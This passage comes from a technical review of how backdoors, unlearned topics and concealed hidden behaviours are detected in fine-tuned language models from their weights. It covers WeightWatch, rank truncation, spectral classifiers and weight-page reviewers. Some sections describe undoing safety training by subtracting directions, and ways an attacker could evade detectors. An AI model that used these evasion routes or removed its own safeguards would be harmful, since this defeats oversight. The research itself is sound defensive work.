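| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 1 | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
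| Full fine-tuning | one string | 15 | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | two strings together | 15 | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | either of two strings | 15 | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned human feedback | one string | 5 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The paper's headline range of 93% to 100% excludes the weak LoRA model in the third row. That model has three triggers, "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI", any one of which activates its backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan believe the monitor missed so many prompts because "2024" and "OpenAI" are common in the conversations used to set the normal ranges. The same words had little effect on detection when they were part of longer trigger phrases, presumably because an ordinary mention of 2024 doesn't activate those backdoors.

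To check this explanation, they trained a similar model with three rare strings. The share flagged before the answer rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end rose only from 67% to 70%. Common trigger words may therefore explain many of the misses before the answer, but they explain few of those that remain at the end. The comparison is rough because the original batch size was unknown and the new model was somewhat incoherent.

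The 45 full fine-tunes are not fully independent, because they come from nine training runs, each saved at five points. The backdoors matured around step 250, and every miss among these fine-tunes came from a model saved at step 100 or 200. For the other two trigger types, the monitor flagged all triggered prompts even at step 100. This suggests that the monitor recognizes a string the fine-tune has learned to treat as special, and doesn't depend on the harmful answer.

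Half of the training examples in these runs contained the full trigger. This favors the monitor because frequent triggers contribute more to $\Delta W$. The quality of the training data also mattered a lot. On an earlier set of full fine-tunes, trained on a small, inconsistent dataset, the monitor flagged only 38% of prompts with a two-string trigger before the answer.

WeightWatch needs only one direction on its list that the trigger excites more than ordinary text does, so 20 directions per matrix are enough for full fine-tunes even though they hold only a small part of the update. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) examined three full fine-tunes of a 270-million-parameter model. In the median layer, the 16 strongest directions held 15% to 19% of the energy in the change to the MLP's writer matrix. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) found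 that even 128 directions held only 42.5% of the energy on average in a 3-billion-parameter model.

### Comparison with two other detectors

BEAT, a detector from other researchers, needs only the model's outputs. It appends an incoming text to a harmful request and checks whether the model stops refusing. Zhong and Raghunathan ran it on the five models with poisoned feedback. At a 2% false positive rate, it detected 32% of triggered prompts on one model and under 10% on each of the others, whereas WeightWatch detected 98.7% to 100% on all five. At a 10% false positive rate, BEAT detected between 2% and 98%, depending on the model.

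BEAT gives false positives on ordinary instructions such as a request to summarize the passage above. The model then summarizes the harmful request instead of refusing it, which looks like the effect of a trigger. The BEAT paper measured false positives on 100 short prompts, so the mixed conversations were a harder test. These rates don't account for BEAT's advantage of working without either model's weights.

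The second comparison is with the activation baseline described earlier, which measures how far the suspect model's activations are from the base model's. It did well on only two of the five models. It also flagged between 39% and 85% of harmful requests that had no trigger, and on one model it flagged 72% of these but only 12% of harmful requests with the trigger. Safety training had also changed the activations on harmful requests, and a single distance can't separate that change from the one caused by the backdoor. WeightWatch measures each direction separately, so a large change along one direction doesn't hide a smaller change along another.

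### Unlearned topics

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested three models that other researchers had trained to lose knowledge or abilities, a procedure called unlearning. For these models, the monitor has to detect a whole topic instead of a fixed string. By the end of the answer, it had flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of harmful requests in a model whose internal representations of such content had been scrambled. For Zephyr-RMU, which had unlearned hazardous biology and hacking, the figure was only 36%. False positive rates were between 0.7% and 1.8%.

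The text that set the normal ranges for these tests excluded conversations about the unlearned topic. An auditor who doesn't know the topic couldn't exclude it, so it might become part of the normal range. Reading the most extreme conversations for each direction avoids this problem. In an unfiltered sample, the phrase "Harry Potter" appeared in 94 extreme conversations for the model that had unlearned it, and in at most four for each of five other models.

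The directions also have a causal role. When the monitor flags an input along $u$, it can subtract that component from the activation:

$$a' = a - (u^\top a)\,u .$$

Unlearning had lowered Zephyr-RMU's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%. The subtraction raised it to 39.7% with the normal thresholds, and to 56.2% with thresholds so tight that they flagged 8.5% of ordinary inputs. In the model with scrambled representations, combining the subtraction with a compliant opening to the answer produced harmful answers to 82% of requests, compared with 9.6% for the best of three earlier attacks. The subtraction did not restore the correct author in the Harry Potter model, whose output still named R.L. Stine. An attacker with both sets of weights can evidently use the same directions to undo safety training.

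### Released models

Zhong and Raghunathan applied the method to the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to see whether it finds anything in models without planted behavior. For each direction, they took ten conversations from each extreme, had GPT-5.1 summarize each group in at most ten words, and counted keywords in the summaries. Qwen had 26 directions whose summaries mentioned emoji, compared with two for Llama and one for OLMo. Llama had the most directions about mathematics. Prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, came up in five directions for Qwen, three for OLMo and one for Llama.

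They then checked some of these findings against the models' behavior. On 50 prompts that invited emoji, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method correctly identified Qwen as using emoji most, but its counts for OLMo and Llama don't reflect the large difference between them.

OLMo's developers publish their training data, which allows a more direct check. Zhong and Raghunathan had a language model classify 3,000 sampled examples by topic. For each topic, the table shows its share of the demonstration data (examples of good answers), its share of the preference data (pairs of better and worse answers), and the number of directions about it.

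| Topic | Demonstration data | Preference data | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 5.57% | 7.30% | 37 |
| Refusals | 1.13% | 0.47% | 16 |
| Mathematics | 7.74% | 4.84% | 15 |
| Midjourney | 0.13% | 0.10% | 3 |
| Marketing | 5.77% | 3.71% | 2 |
| Politics | 3.74% | 1.74% | 0 |

The Midjourney result is impressive because the method detected a topic that appears in only about one in a thousand examples. But marketing was roughly forty times as common and produced fewer directions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data on a topic doesn't always change a model's behavior, noting that OLMo stayed poor at mathematics despite the many examples. This is plausible, but it also means that a mismatch between the directions and the training data is only weak evidence against the method.

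The summaries may also have omitted some topics. For one Llama direction, two of the ten extreme conversations were about Chinese political doctrine, but the ten-word summary covers only the fact that sentences break off midway. Politics appears in the summaries of six Qwen directions and in none for the other models, yet the Chinese word for socialism appeared in 15 of Qwen's extreme conversations, 11 of OLMo's and 10 of Llama's. These conversation counts are also noisy, because they cover only the most extreme conversation at each end of a direction. The method is best used to generate hypotheses to test on the model.

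### The need for a base model

An auditor without the base model could apply the SVD to the suspect model's own weights. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on the five models trained with poisoned feedback, at a false positive rate of about 10%. Before the answer began, the monitor flagged every triggered prompt on two models, 41% on a third, and 7% and 6% on the other two. The last two figures are below the false positive rate, so the monitor was useless on those models before the answer began.

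They suspect that the main cause is noise from the random initial weights. Another possible cause, as noted earlier, is that a large change within $\Delta W$ can lie along a direction where the full matrix has a small gain. Subtracting the base weights removes both problems.

The base model can be older than the last version before the poisoning. For the models with poisoned feedback, Zhong and Raghunathan subtracted the original Llama 2 7B, which had no chat or safety training. The differences therefore contained all of that training as well as the backdoor, and the monitor still worked. But the two models' coordinates have to match, so an attacker could defeat the subtraction by reordering the suspect model's hidden dimensions. The unusually large difference would reveal the reordering, though.

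### Rank truncation and AuditBench

Rank truncation uses the same decomposition to change the model instead of monitoring it. *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes replacing each adapter matrix with its first component:

$$W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W \;\longrightarrow\; W_{\text{base}} + \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top .$$

The auditor then asks the altered model about its own unusual behavior. The auditor hopes that the model still has the hidden behavior but has lost the training not to disclose it.

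The test models come from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which implants 14 hidden behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering every user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. *AuditBench* implants each behavior by training the model on either 40,000 documents that describe it as having the behavior, or 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behavior mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. It then trains each model not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model evasive answers to imitate, or KTO, which also penalizes confessions. The combinations give $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models. All the training used LoRA.

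Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often an automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could identify the behavior in ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It had a second model write many openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text outside the chat format. Tools that read activations helped a little on the easiest models, but on average they did worse than ordinary chat on the KTO models. Several of these tools used activations from 50 generic prompts, which may never have triggered a conditional behavior.

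None of the activation tools helped the investigator find the model that flatters Anthropic researchers. But when the investigator had the model write the user's side of conversations, it wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, which is the condition that triggers the flattery. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on one trained on conversations.

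The LessWrong post tested rank truncation by asking each truncated model 15 general questions and giving the answers to GPT-5, which had ten guesses. The post repeated this experiment nine times. Success rates were 85% to 98% on models trained on documents, but only 18% to 38% on models trained on conversations.

The high figures are less of an advance than they seem, because the plain-text tool had already reached 87% and 83% on the two groups of document-trained models without using the base model's weights. The investigator models also differed, and GPT-5 may guess better than Haiku 4.5. Asking the untruncated models the same questions and giving their answers to GPT-5 would isolate the effect of truncation.

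The figures are probably low because the method relies on the model describing itself, and removing the concealment can't produce self-knowledge that the model never had. Before the training against confession, document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and conversation-trained ones only 10.5%. Truncation also did worse on behaviors that appear only in certain situations, such as inserting hidden messages when the model infers that it is producing training data. This is discouraging for finding backdoors, which are conditional by definition.

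### Why truncation might work

*svd on weight differences for model auditing* hypothesizes that the first component of each matrix contains the hidden behavior and the weaker components contain its concealment. As evidence, it cites that most matrices in an example adapter had stable ranks between 1 and 2, and that document-trained adapters were more concentrated than conversation-trained ones. It acknowledges that the hypothesis is unverified and that there is no strong reason to expect training to separate behaviors this way.

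The hypothesis is easier to examine because Sheshadri and colleagues trained one adapter for the behavior, froze it, trained a second for the concealment, and added the two. But the SVD of a sum recovers the original parts only if they are orthogonal on both the input and the output side. Suppose the behavior contributes $uu^\top$ and the concealment $pp^\top$, where $u$ and $p$ are unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.5. The sum has singular values 1.5 and 0.5, and its top direction lies halfway between $u$ and $p$. Keeping only that direction retains equal amounts of both, even though the stable rank is only about 1.1. A low stable rank is therefore not evidence that the first component contains only the behavior.

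Truncation may instead work because it weakens the whole adapter and the concealment fails first. Scaling down the full adapter without truncating it would test this. Researchers with access to the two separate adapters could also measure directly how much each contributes to the top direction.

The post includes a small test on a model with many hidden behaviors, which other researchers had trained to exploit 52 biases of reward models (the models that score answers during training). One such bias favors numbers written with a decimal place, as in "August has 31.0 days". The investigator, which could make only ten guesses, identified none of the biases with one component per matrix and three with either two or three components. With three components, it also suspected that reward models were involved. The adapter's stable ranks were much higher than those in AuditBench, which fits the idea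 that several behaviors need several components, but one model and a few correct guesses are weak evidence.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a conference version of the work (ICML 2026), reports the same split between the two kinds of model. It adds a method called adversarial decoding, which needs only the models' outputs. The method compares the scores that the suspect model and a reference model give each possible next token and amplifies the differences, so that words the suspect model would normally suppress appear in the output. The reference can be the base model or a model with a safety prompt. Adversarial decoding performs as well as rank truncation, so success on these models doesn't depend on reading the weights.

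Rank truncation is also unlikely to work the same way on full fine-tunes. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes a truncation experiment on a Qwen2.5-32B model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. With the full update, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 22% to 24% of the time. As the researchers kept more components of the update, the rate rose steadily toward that level, while the rate for a control trained on good medical advice stayed flat. The misalignment was spread over many directions, so keeping only the first would have removed most of it.

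## Judging a model from its weights without running it

WeightWatch and rank truncation involve running the model, but a team that has just downloaded one may want to judge it before running it. A site that hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters has too many to test each one on a large set of prompts. Researchers have tried two ways of judging a whole model from its files. One is to train a classifier on summary statistics of many adapters, some clean and some backdoored. The other is to translate the weight difference into tokens and compare these with what the fine-tuning was supposed to change.

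### Spectral classifiers for LoRA adapters

A backdoor often links one trigger to one fixed response. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, expect such a simple rule to concentrate an adapter's update in a few directions. They compute five statistics for each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in one layer. Two of them measure size: the largest singular value and the Frobenius norm. The next two describe how evenly the singular values share their total:

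$$c = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_j \pi_j \ln \pi_j, \quad\text{where } \pi_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_t \sigma_t}.$$

The concentration $c$ is the largest singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. The entropy $H$ is zero if only one singular value is nonzero, and reaches its maximum, $\ln r$, if all $r$ are equal. Singular values of 6 and 2 give a $c$ of 0.75 and an $H$ of 0.56, while two equal values give 0.5 and 0.69. The fifth statistic is the kurtosis of the matrix entries, which is the average fourth power of their deviations from the mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is 3 for normally distributed entries and rises when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

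The singular values of a LoRA update $BA$ take very little computation. If $B = Q_B R_B$ and $A^\top = Q_A R_A$, where the columns of $Q_B$ and $Q_A$ are orthonormal, then $BA$ has the same nonzero singular values as $R_B R_A^\top$, which is a 16-by-16 matrix for an adapter of rank 16. A logistic regression then turns a weighted sum of the resulting twenty statistics into a probability that the adapter is backdoored.

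An earlier version of the work, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, reports 97% accuracy and a false positive rate below 2% on 500 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B (400 clean and 100 poisoned). For each of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the revised version uses 500 adapters to train a classifier and set its threshold, then tests it on another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters. The classifiers made no errors in these tests. But with only 50 clean test adapters per family, the true false positive rate could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. Even a 2% rate would produce 2,000 false alarms on a site with 100,000 clean adapters.

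The test adapters were also very similar to the training adapters. Both sets used the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", and the clean test adapters came from four of the eight datasets used in training. The adapters acted on layer 21, the layer the classifier reads. Clean and poisoned adapters were much harder to separate in layers 3 and 9.

The method needs labeled clean and poisoned adapters for each model family. The most informative single statistic was concentration for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues note that the direction of a difference can flip from one model to another. An auditor therefore can't treat low entropy as a warning sign in every model. A detector trained only on clean models wouldn't need poisoned examples, but Bulut reports that an earlier one, which judged models by their outputs, worked on some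 tasks and failed on others.

### Attacks the classifier has not seen

An attacker can choose a method that the classifier never saw in training. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with a more detailed set of statistics. It splits the query and value updates in every layer by attention head (the parallel units that make up an attention layer). For each head, it takes the query update, the value update and their sum, and records the eight largest singular values and eight summary statistics of each. On Llama 2 7B this gives 49,152 numbers per adapter, which again go into a logistic regression.

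The table shows the AUC on Llama 2 7B when Z-PEFT was trained without one kind of adapter. AUC is the probability that a random backdoored adapter scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Left out of training | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.999 |
| One LoRA rank, from 8 to 2,048 | 0.96–1.00 |
| One of four attacks on news classifiers | 0.91–0.99 |
| The "Alpaca" attack on an instruction-following model | 0.64 |
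| All AdaLoRA adapters | 0.26 |

AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA that redistributes rank among the matrices during training. An AUC of 0.26 means that clean AdaLoRA adapters usually looked more suspicious than backdoored ones. An auditor can see that a file contains an unfamiliar type of adapter and ignore the score, but has no such warning of an unfamiliar attack. The same classifier scored 0.64 on the Alpaca attack, and 1.00 after training on examples of it.

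On the four news attacks, Z-PEFT averaged 0.943. PEFTGuard, a neural network that reads the raw adapter weights, averaged 0.840 with training limited to 24 hours. The detector from *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, which had been 97% accurate on its own benchmark, averaged 0.468. It scored only between 0.41 and 0.64 on three of the attacks even after training on them, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain its low average. More likely, a few statistics from one layer carry little information about adapters that someone else trained differently.

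Pitzalis and colleagues also report accuracies, but they set the threshold using the number of backdoored adapters in the test set. An auditor wouldn't know this number, so the AUC is more useful.

### Larger models

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) gives the clearest example of a weight statistic that fails on a larger model. The paper's adapters turn a Qwen 2.5 model into a filter that labels user prompts as attacks or benign. The backdoor makes the filter label any prompt that begins with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" as benign. To compute the statistic, Lelle divided the Frobenius norm of the update to each of the 196 matrices that an adapter changes by the square root of the number of entries, then took the standard deviation of the 196 results.

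On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this number separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones perfectly (AUC 1.00). On the 7-billion-parameter model, its AUC was about 0.65 with 19 poisoned and four clean adapters, and none of the 19 statistics tested exceeded 0.70. Random variation between training runs caused the drop. Poisoning shifted the statistic by 4.2 times its standard deviation among clean adapters on the small model, but by only 0.26 times on the large one. The random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data, mattered more than the number of poisoned examples.

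The backdoor worked at least as well on the larger model. With five poisoned training examples, it succeeded 26% of the time at 7 billion parameters and never at 1.5 billion. Lelle also tried a behavioral test that puts various phrases in front of prompts and measures how often the label changes. In a first check, a threshold set on the small model flagged all six poisoned 7B adapters and passed the clean one. But the phrases included other RFC references, which resemble the trigger. When no phrase resembled the trigger, the test missed six of the 30 poisoned adapters on the small model.

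These results don't establish that size alone hides a backdoor. Pitzalis and colleagues obtained AUCs of 0.999 on Llama 2 7B and 0.998 on Llama 2 13B for attacks that were in the training data. Their classifier learned from labeled adapters and combined thousands of statistics, while Lelle tested one statistic at a time. Four clean adapters are also too few to show how much clean adapters normally vary. In a third experiment, on Llama 3.2 1B, the statistic that had worked on the small Qwen model dropped to 0.56, while four others reached 1.00. But this experiment had only three clean and three poisoned adapters, and a statistic unrelated to poisoning would separate them perfectly one time in ten.

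TrojAI, a program run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, reached a similar conclusion from a much wider range of models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has a reference set, but becomes much less effective on large, complex models. Trigger inversion, which searches for the trigger, was slower but arguably the program's most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

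One of TrojAI's weight classifiers had an AUC of 0.99 in two rounds on malware detectors and 0.95 on language models, but only 0.75 on object detectors and 0.72 in a third malware round. In a separate comparison with the dataset and trigger type held fixed, detection got worse as models got larger. The TrojAI report attributes this to large models' spare capacity, which lets many small weight changes add up to a backdoor. It also warns that larger models yield more features, so the classifier needs more training examples, and that different architectures are hard to compare.

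Another problem is that the order of hidden units is arbitrary in networks trained from scratch. A linear classifier on the weights of small digit-recognition networks had an AUC of 0.54, hardly better than guessing. Sorting the entries of each weight tensor by size before classification raised the AUC to 0.87. But on one set of fine-tuned image models, sorting lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80, presumably because models fine-tuned from the same base mostly keep its order, and sorting discards each weight's position.

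Reese and colleagues also point out that a weight classifier produces a probability but no trigger or other direct evidence of a backdoor. They suggest using it to screen models quickly, then running trigger inversion on the suspicious ones.

### Why an unusual spectrum is not evidence of harm

Singular values contain no information about which inputs activate an update's directions or how the update changes the output. Replacing the four vectors in the update $6\,u_1v_1^\top + 2\,u_2v_2^\top$ with any others that are also orthonormal on each side leaves the norm, concentration and entropy unchanged. Yet one version could make a model send a company's data to an attacker, while another could make it add a harmless comment to the company's code. Kurtosis can change, but it measures only how uneven the matrix entries are.

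The classifiers therefore work when the backdoored and clean adapters in the training set have different spectra, whatever the cause. Such differences don't hold in general. Altaf's most concentrated updates came from training on scrambled text, not from a backdoor. In Lelle's small-model experiment, most measures of concentration performed close to chance, but the average entropy of the MLP updates had an AUC of 0.92. Lelle therefore goes too far in treating the near-chance results as decisive evidence that the backdoor is not concentrated in a few directions.

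Legitimate edits can look suspicious too. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) tried to identify models whose refusals had been removed by editing the weights. The audit combined a weight measure similar to WeightWatch's with a measure based on activations. It caught 53 of 57 such models but could not separate the other four from the 37 benign edits. According to Bulut, the weight measure responds to any low-rank edit.

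To Bulut's knowledge, no one has tested these weight-based detectors on clean models that have a harmless rule affecting the output as narrowly as a backdoor would, or a backdoor-like change that the user requested. The published false positive rates come mostly from models fine-tuned on ordinary tasks, so they don't measure how often a detector would flag a legitimate narrow change.

Sometimes even a perfect understanding of a model's weights wouldn't be enough to tell whether the model is malicious. For example, a company might ask a supplier to make its coding model send web requests to a new domain. If the company had not asked for this, the same change to the weights would be an attack. A classifier that reads only the weights has to label both cases the same way, so it will be wrong in one of them.

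### Turning a weight difference into one page

Bulut's November 2026 study addresses this by giving the auditor a brief of a few sentences describing what the fine-tuning was meant to change. The base model is a 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3 trained to write code. The trigger for the main backdoor is a project name such as "the Beech trial". When the prompt contains it, the model writes code that contacts `billing.northwind.invalid` instead of `billing.northwind.test`.

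A fixed script summarizes the weight difference in two tables of 40 rows each. For the first table, it takes the 16 strongest output-side singular directions of every writer matrix's change, treating each attention head separately. It adds the changes to the 32 MLP units whose output weights changed most. Over 18 layers this gives 2,304 directions. The script scores each direction $u$ against the whole vocabulary:

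$$s = W_U\,(g \odot u).$$

$W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its final residual stream into token scores, $g$ is the scaling in the last normalization layer, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. A token ranks high in the table if it aligns unusually well with some singular direction, is uncommon in normal answers, and rarely shows up in 30 clean reference fine-tunes. Because the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, the table can't show whether the fine-tune makes a token more or less likely.

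As noted earlier, the top 16 directions held only 15% to 19% of the energy of the change to a typical MLP writer matrix. In just 10 of 17 backdoored models used during development did the directions reveal both "test" and its replacement, "invalid". The second table therefore uses the whole change to one component, the MLP of the last layer. Let $M$ be the function this MLP computes, including its normalization, and let $e_t$ be the vector that represents token $t$ at the model's input. The script computes

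$$d_t = M_{\text{suspect}}(e_t) - M_{\text{base}}(e_t)$$

and scores $d_t$ against the vocabulary in the same way. It does this for the 115 different tokens in the sample answers to six ordinary coding tasks, and lists the five tokens that the fine-tune raises most in each case. So the script does evaluate one part of the suspect model, but only on single token vectors and never on a prompt.

Gemma uses the same vectors to represent tokens at its input and output. A residual stream that resembles the vector for "test" can therefore mean that the model is about to write "test". On one backdoored model's page, the token raised most in the row for "test" is "invalid", a pairing that appears in none of 22 clean reference fine-tunes. The row's score of 9.9 is not unusual, since the highest-scoring row in each clean fine-tune scores between 5.8 and 14.2. The row is suspicious because every host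 name in the sample tasks ends in "test", and the fine-tune pushes the model to write something else there.

A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then reads the page, the six tasks and the brief. The standard brief says that the fine-tune should improve code for web requests without changing which hosts they go to. GPT-6 Astra lists up to three changes it infers from the page and estimates the probability that the fine-tune does something security-relevant that the brief doesn't cover. An estimate above 50% counts as a flag.

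### What the reviewer found

Bulut fixed the prompt, the threshold and the criteria for success before building the test set. Of the 48 models trained with the main backdoor, 47 learned it reliably. All the models in this table are full fine-tunes.

| Models and evidence | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Backdoored, standard brief | 40 of 47 |
| Backdoored, rows showing the redirect removed | 0 of 47 |
| Backdoored, equally many other rows removed | 41 of 47 |
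| Backdoored, brief allows this redirect | 1 of 47 |
| Backdoored, brief allows a redirect to another domain | 42 of 47 |
| Clean, standard brief | 7 of 320 |
| Harmless hidden rule, standard brief | 0 of 16 |

In all 40 detections, the reviewer correctly described the change as replacing the host's ending with "invalid". It wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%, with an upper bound of 4.1% at 95% confidence). Detection was less reliable when the backdoor made up less of the training data. The reviewer caught 15 of 16 models when 22% of the examples were poisoned, but 11 of 16 when 4% were.

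The removal test is good evidence that the verdict depends on the relevant rows, and the changed briefs show that the reviewer doesn't flag a redirect automatically. In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave a language model the raw weights and tools to analyze them. It picked the backdoored model in all 17 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, but flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models when it judged each alone. It often found the changed output but wouldn't call it a backdoor without knowing the trigger. A reviewer with a brief doesn't need the trigger, because it only has to decide whether anyone asked for the change. The pilot and the main study differed in other ways too, so the improvement may not come from the brief alone.

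In another control, Bulut trained 640 clean models on answers that contained ".invalid" addresses because the tasks had asked for them, and the reviewer flagged only 5. But the word hardly ever appeared on these models' pages, probably because the base model could already write such addresses on request. So the control shows that the pages rarely list words merely because they occurred in training, but not whether the reviewer could tell such a word from one that reflects a hidden rule.

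### Limits of the page and the reviewer

A short script may be able to replace the language model. Bulut wrote one that looks for rows where a new word appears as part of a host name or path. Like the language model, it flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, but it had 26 false positives instead of 7. On a wider set of cases, including those with changed briefs, the script had a balanced accuracy of 88.8%, compared with 92.8% for the language model. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on cases that should and should not raise a flag.) The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 9.2 points, so the study does not establish that the language model is more accurate. The language model is more convenient because it reads an ordinary brief and explains its finding in words.

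Running the model also revealed more than reading its weights. Bulut ran the base and suspect models on the six sample tasks with their answers, making twelve runs, none with the trigger. A second script listed the tokens that the suspect model made at least twice as likely as the base model did. The same reviewer, given this list instead of the weight page, flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored full fine-tunes, up from 40, though the improvement could be chance ($p = 0.07$). The backdoor had evidently made "invalid" more likely after ordinary prompts too, though usually not likely enough for the model to write it.

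The gap was much larger on LoRA adapters. The reviewer flagged none of the 48 backdoored adapters using the weight page and 41 using the output comparison. These adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the last MLP was identical to the base model's and the second table was empty. The first table listed a form of "invalid" for 7 of the 48. A page designed for attention updates might do better.

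The page also worked less well on backdoors it wasn't designed for. The reviewer caught 14 of 16 redirects to another new destination and 11 of 16 redirects to a look-alike domain. It caught 6 of 15 models that added an extra request and none of the 12 that changed a single character of the host name. When a different language model proposed harmful rules, such as an error check that no longer checks anything, the reviewer flagged 2 of 16. The page seems to work mainly when a backdoor replaces a whole token at a place the sample tasks cover. The standard brief also helps the reviewer by mentioning hosts explicitly.

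In a small trial on a 1-billion-parameter model, the reviewer flagged all 9 backdoored fine-tunes and none of the 27 clean ones. Unlike in Lelle's experiment, the backdoor's row stood out more than on the smaller model, but three training seeds are too few to show a trend. As a reviewer, Gemini 4 Argon did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, while a smaller open-weight model flagged none of the 47 backdoored fine-tunes.

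None of these studies tested an attacker who trains against the detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect that such an attacker could spread the update over more directions, perhaps making the backdoor less reliable. With Bulut's method, the supplier controls the weights from which the script computes the page, and so might be able to fill the page with tokens that mislead the reviewer.

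## Testing a weight change against the tokens that can reach it

Bulut's page includes results from feeding single token vectors into one changed layer and looking for an unexpected output. Khilar similarly uses tokens to look for the trigger. Without running the suspect model, the method measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the early reader matrices' response to each token in the vocabulary, then returns the token that stands out most. If the method works, that token is part of the trigger phrase.

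The method still uses the weight difference but tests it only on vectors that real tokens produce. A direction with a large gain therefore matters only if some token's vector has a component along it. The method treats all tokens equally, regardless of how often users type them.

### How the statistic works

The first step is to record what each token looks like inside the trusted base model. A token enters the network as a fixed vector, its embedding, but every layer adds to the residual stream, so the matrices in layer 6 receive something quite different. Khilar places each token $k$ after five neutral openings, such as "The" and "She explained that", and runs the base model. The token's representation at layer $\ell$ is the average of the vectors that reach the layer's reader matrices at that token's position:

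$$x_\ell(k) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{c=1}^{5} \operatorname{norm}_\ell\big(h_\ell(c, k)\big).$$

Here $h_\ell(c,k)$ is the residual stream after opening $c$ and token $k$, and $\operatorname{norm}_\ell$ is the layer's rescaling of its input. SmolLM2-360M, the 360-million-parameter model in most of the experiments, has 49,152 tokens, so this requires 245,760 short runs, which take less than fifteen minutes on one GPU. An auditor can reuse the results for every fine-tune of the same base model.

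Next, Khilar subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune from those of the suspect. This differs from the usual weight difference, which subtracts the base model:

$$D = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{clean}} = \Delta W_{\text{suspect}} - \Delta W_{\text{clean}}.$$

Changes that both fine-tunes share cancel. The raw score of a token is the length of the vector that $D$ produces from its representation, averaged over a group of matrices $\mathcal{M}_\ell$:

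$$s_\ell(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_\ell|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_\ell} \big\|D^M_\ell\, x_\ell(k)\big\|.$$

Each layer has two groups, which Khilar scores separately: the query, key and value matrices of attention, and the input matrices of the MLP.

The third step is to compare this score with what is normal for the same token. Five more clean fine-tunes of the base model form ten pairs, and each pair gives a difference between two clean models. If $\mu_\ell(k)$ and $\tau_\ell(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score over these pairs, its standardized score is

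$$z_\ell(k) = \frac{s_\ell(k) - \mu_\ell(k)}{\tau_\ell(k)}.$$

Khilar raises the smallest standard deviations to a minimum value because ten pairs can have similar values by chance, which can make an ordinary token look extreme.

Finally, the method takes each token's highest score across layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 and both groups of matrices. The maximum works better than an average because a trigger may affect only one of these ten combinations of layer and group. The method then discards tokens that contain anything but letters or have fewer than three letters, and returns the remaining token with the highest score. The phrase "Quartz ledger:" consists of the tokens "Qu", "artz", " ledger" and ":", and the method returns "ledger".

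### Reachability over the vocabulary

Writing $D$ in terms of its singular values and directions shows how this differs from the earlier rankings. For one matrix,

$$\|D\,x_\ell(k)\|^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,\big(v_i^\top x_\ell(k)\big)^2 .$$

The sum includes every direction, so the auditor doesn't have to decide how many of the strongest to keep. In the earlier three-direction example, if single tokens excite the directions, the raw scores equal the worst-prompt scores, which are 30 for the trigger and at most 8 for everyday tokens.

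This test searches possible inputs rather than typical inputs or arbitrary vectors, but it covers only a small part of them, namely each token after five openings in the base model. The word "ledger" has a different representation after "Quartz" than after "The", and the suspect model's early layers may change it further. The search could therefore miss a matrix that responds only to the full phrase "Quartz ledger".

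The score also leaves out observability, which is whether later layers pass a change on to the output. It measures only how much a layer's response to a token changed.

### Why clean fine-tunes resemble each other

The raw token scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes have a correlation of 0.78, so one set predicts about 61% of the variance in the other. Khilar attributes this to the base model, whose fine-tunes tend to change the same dominant directions. Tokens differ by orders of magnitude in how well they line up with those directions, and a token that lines up well gets a high raw score in almost any fine-tune.

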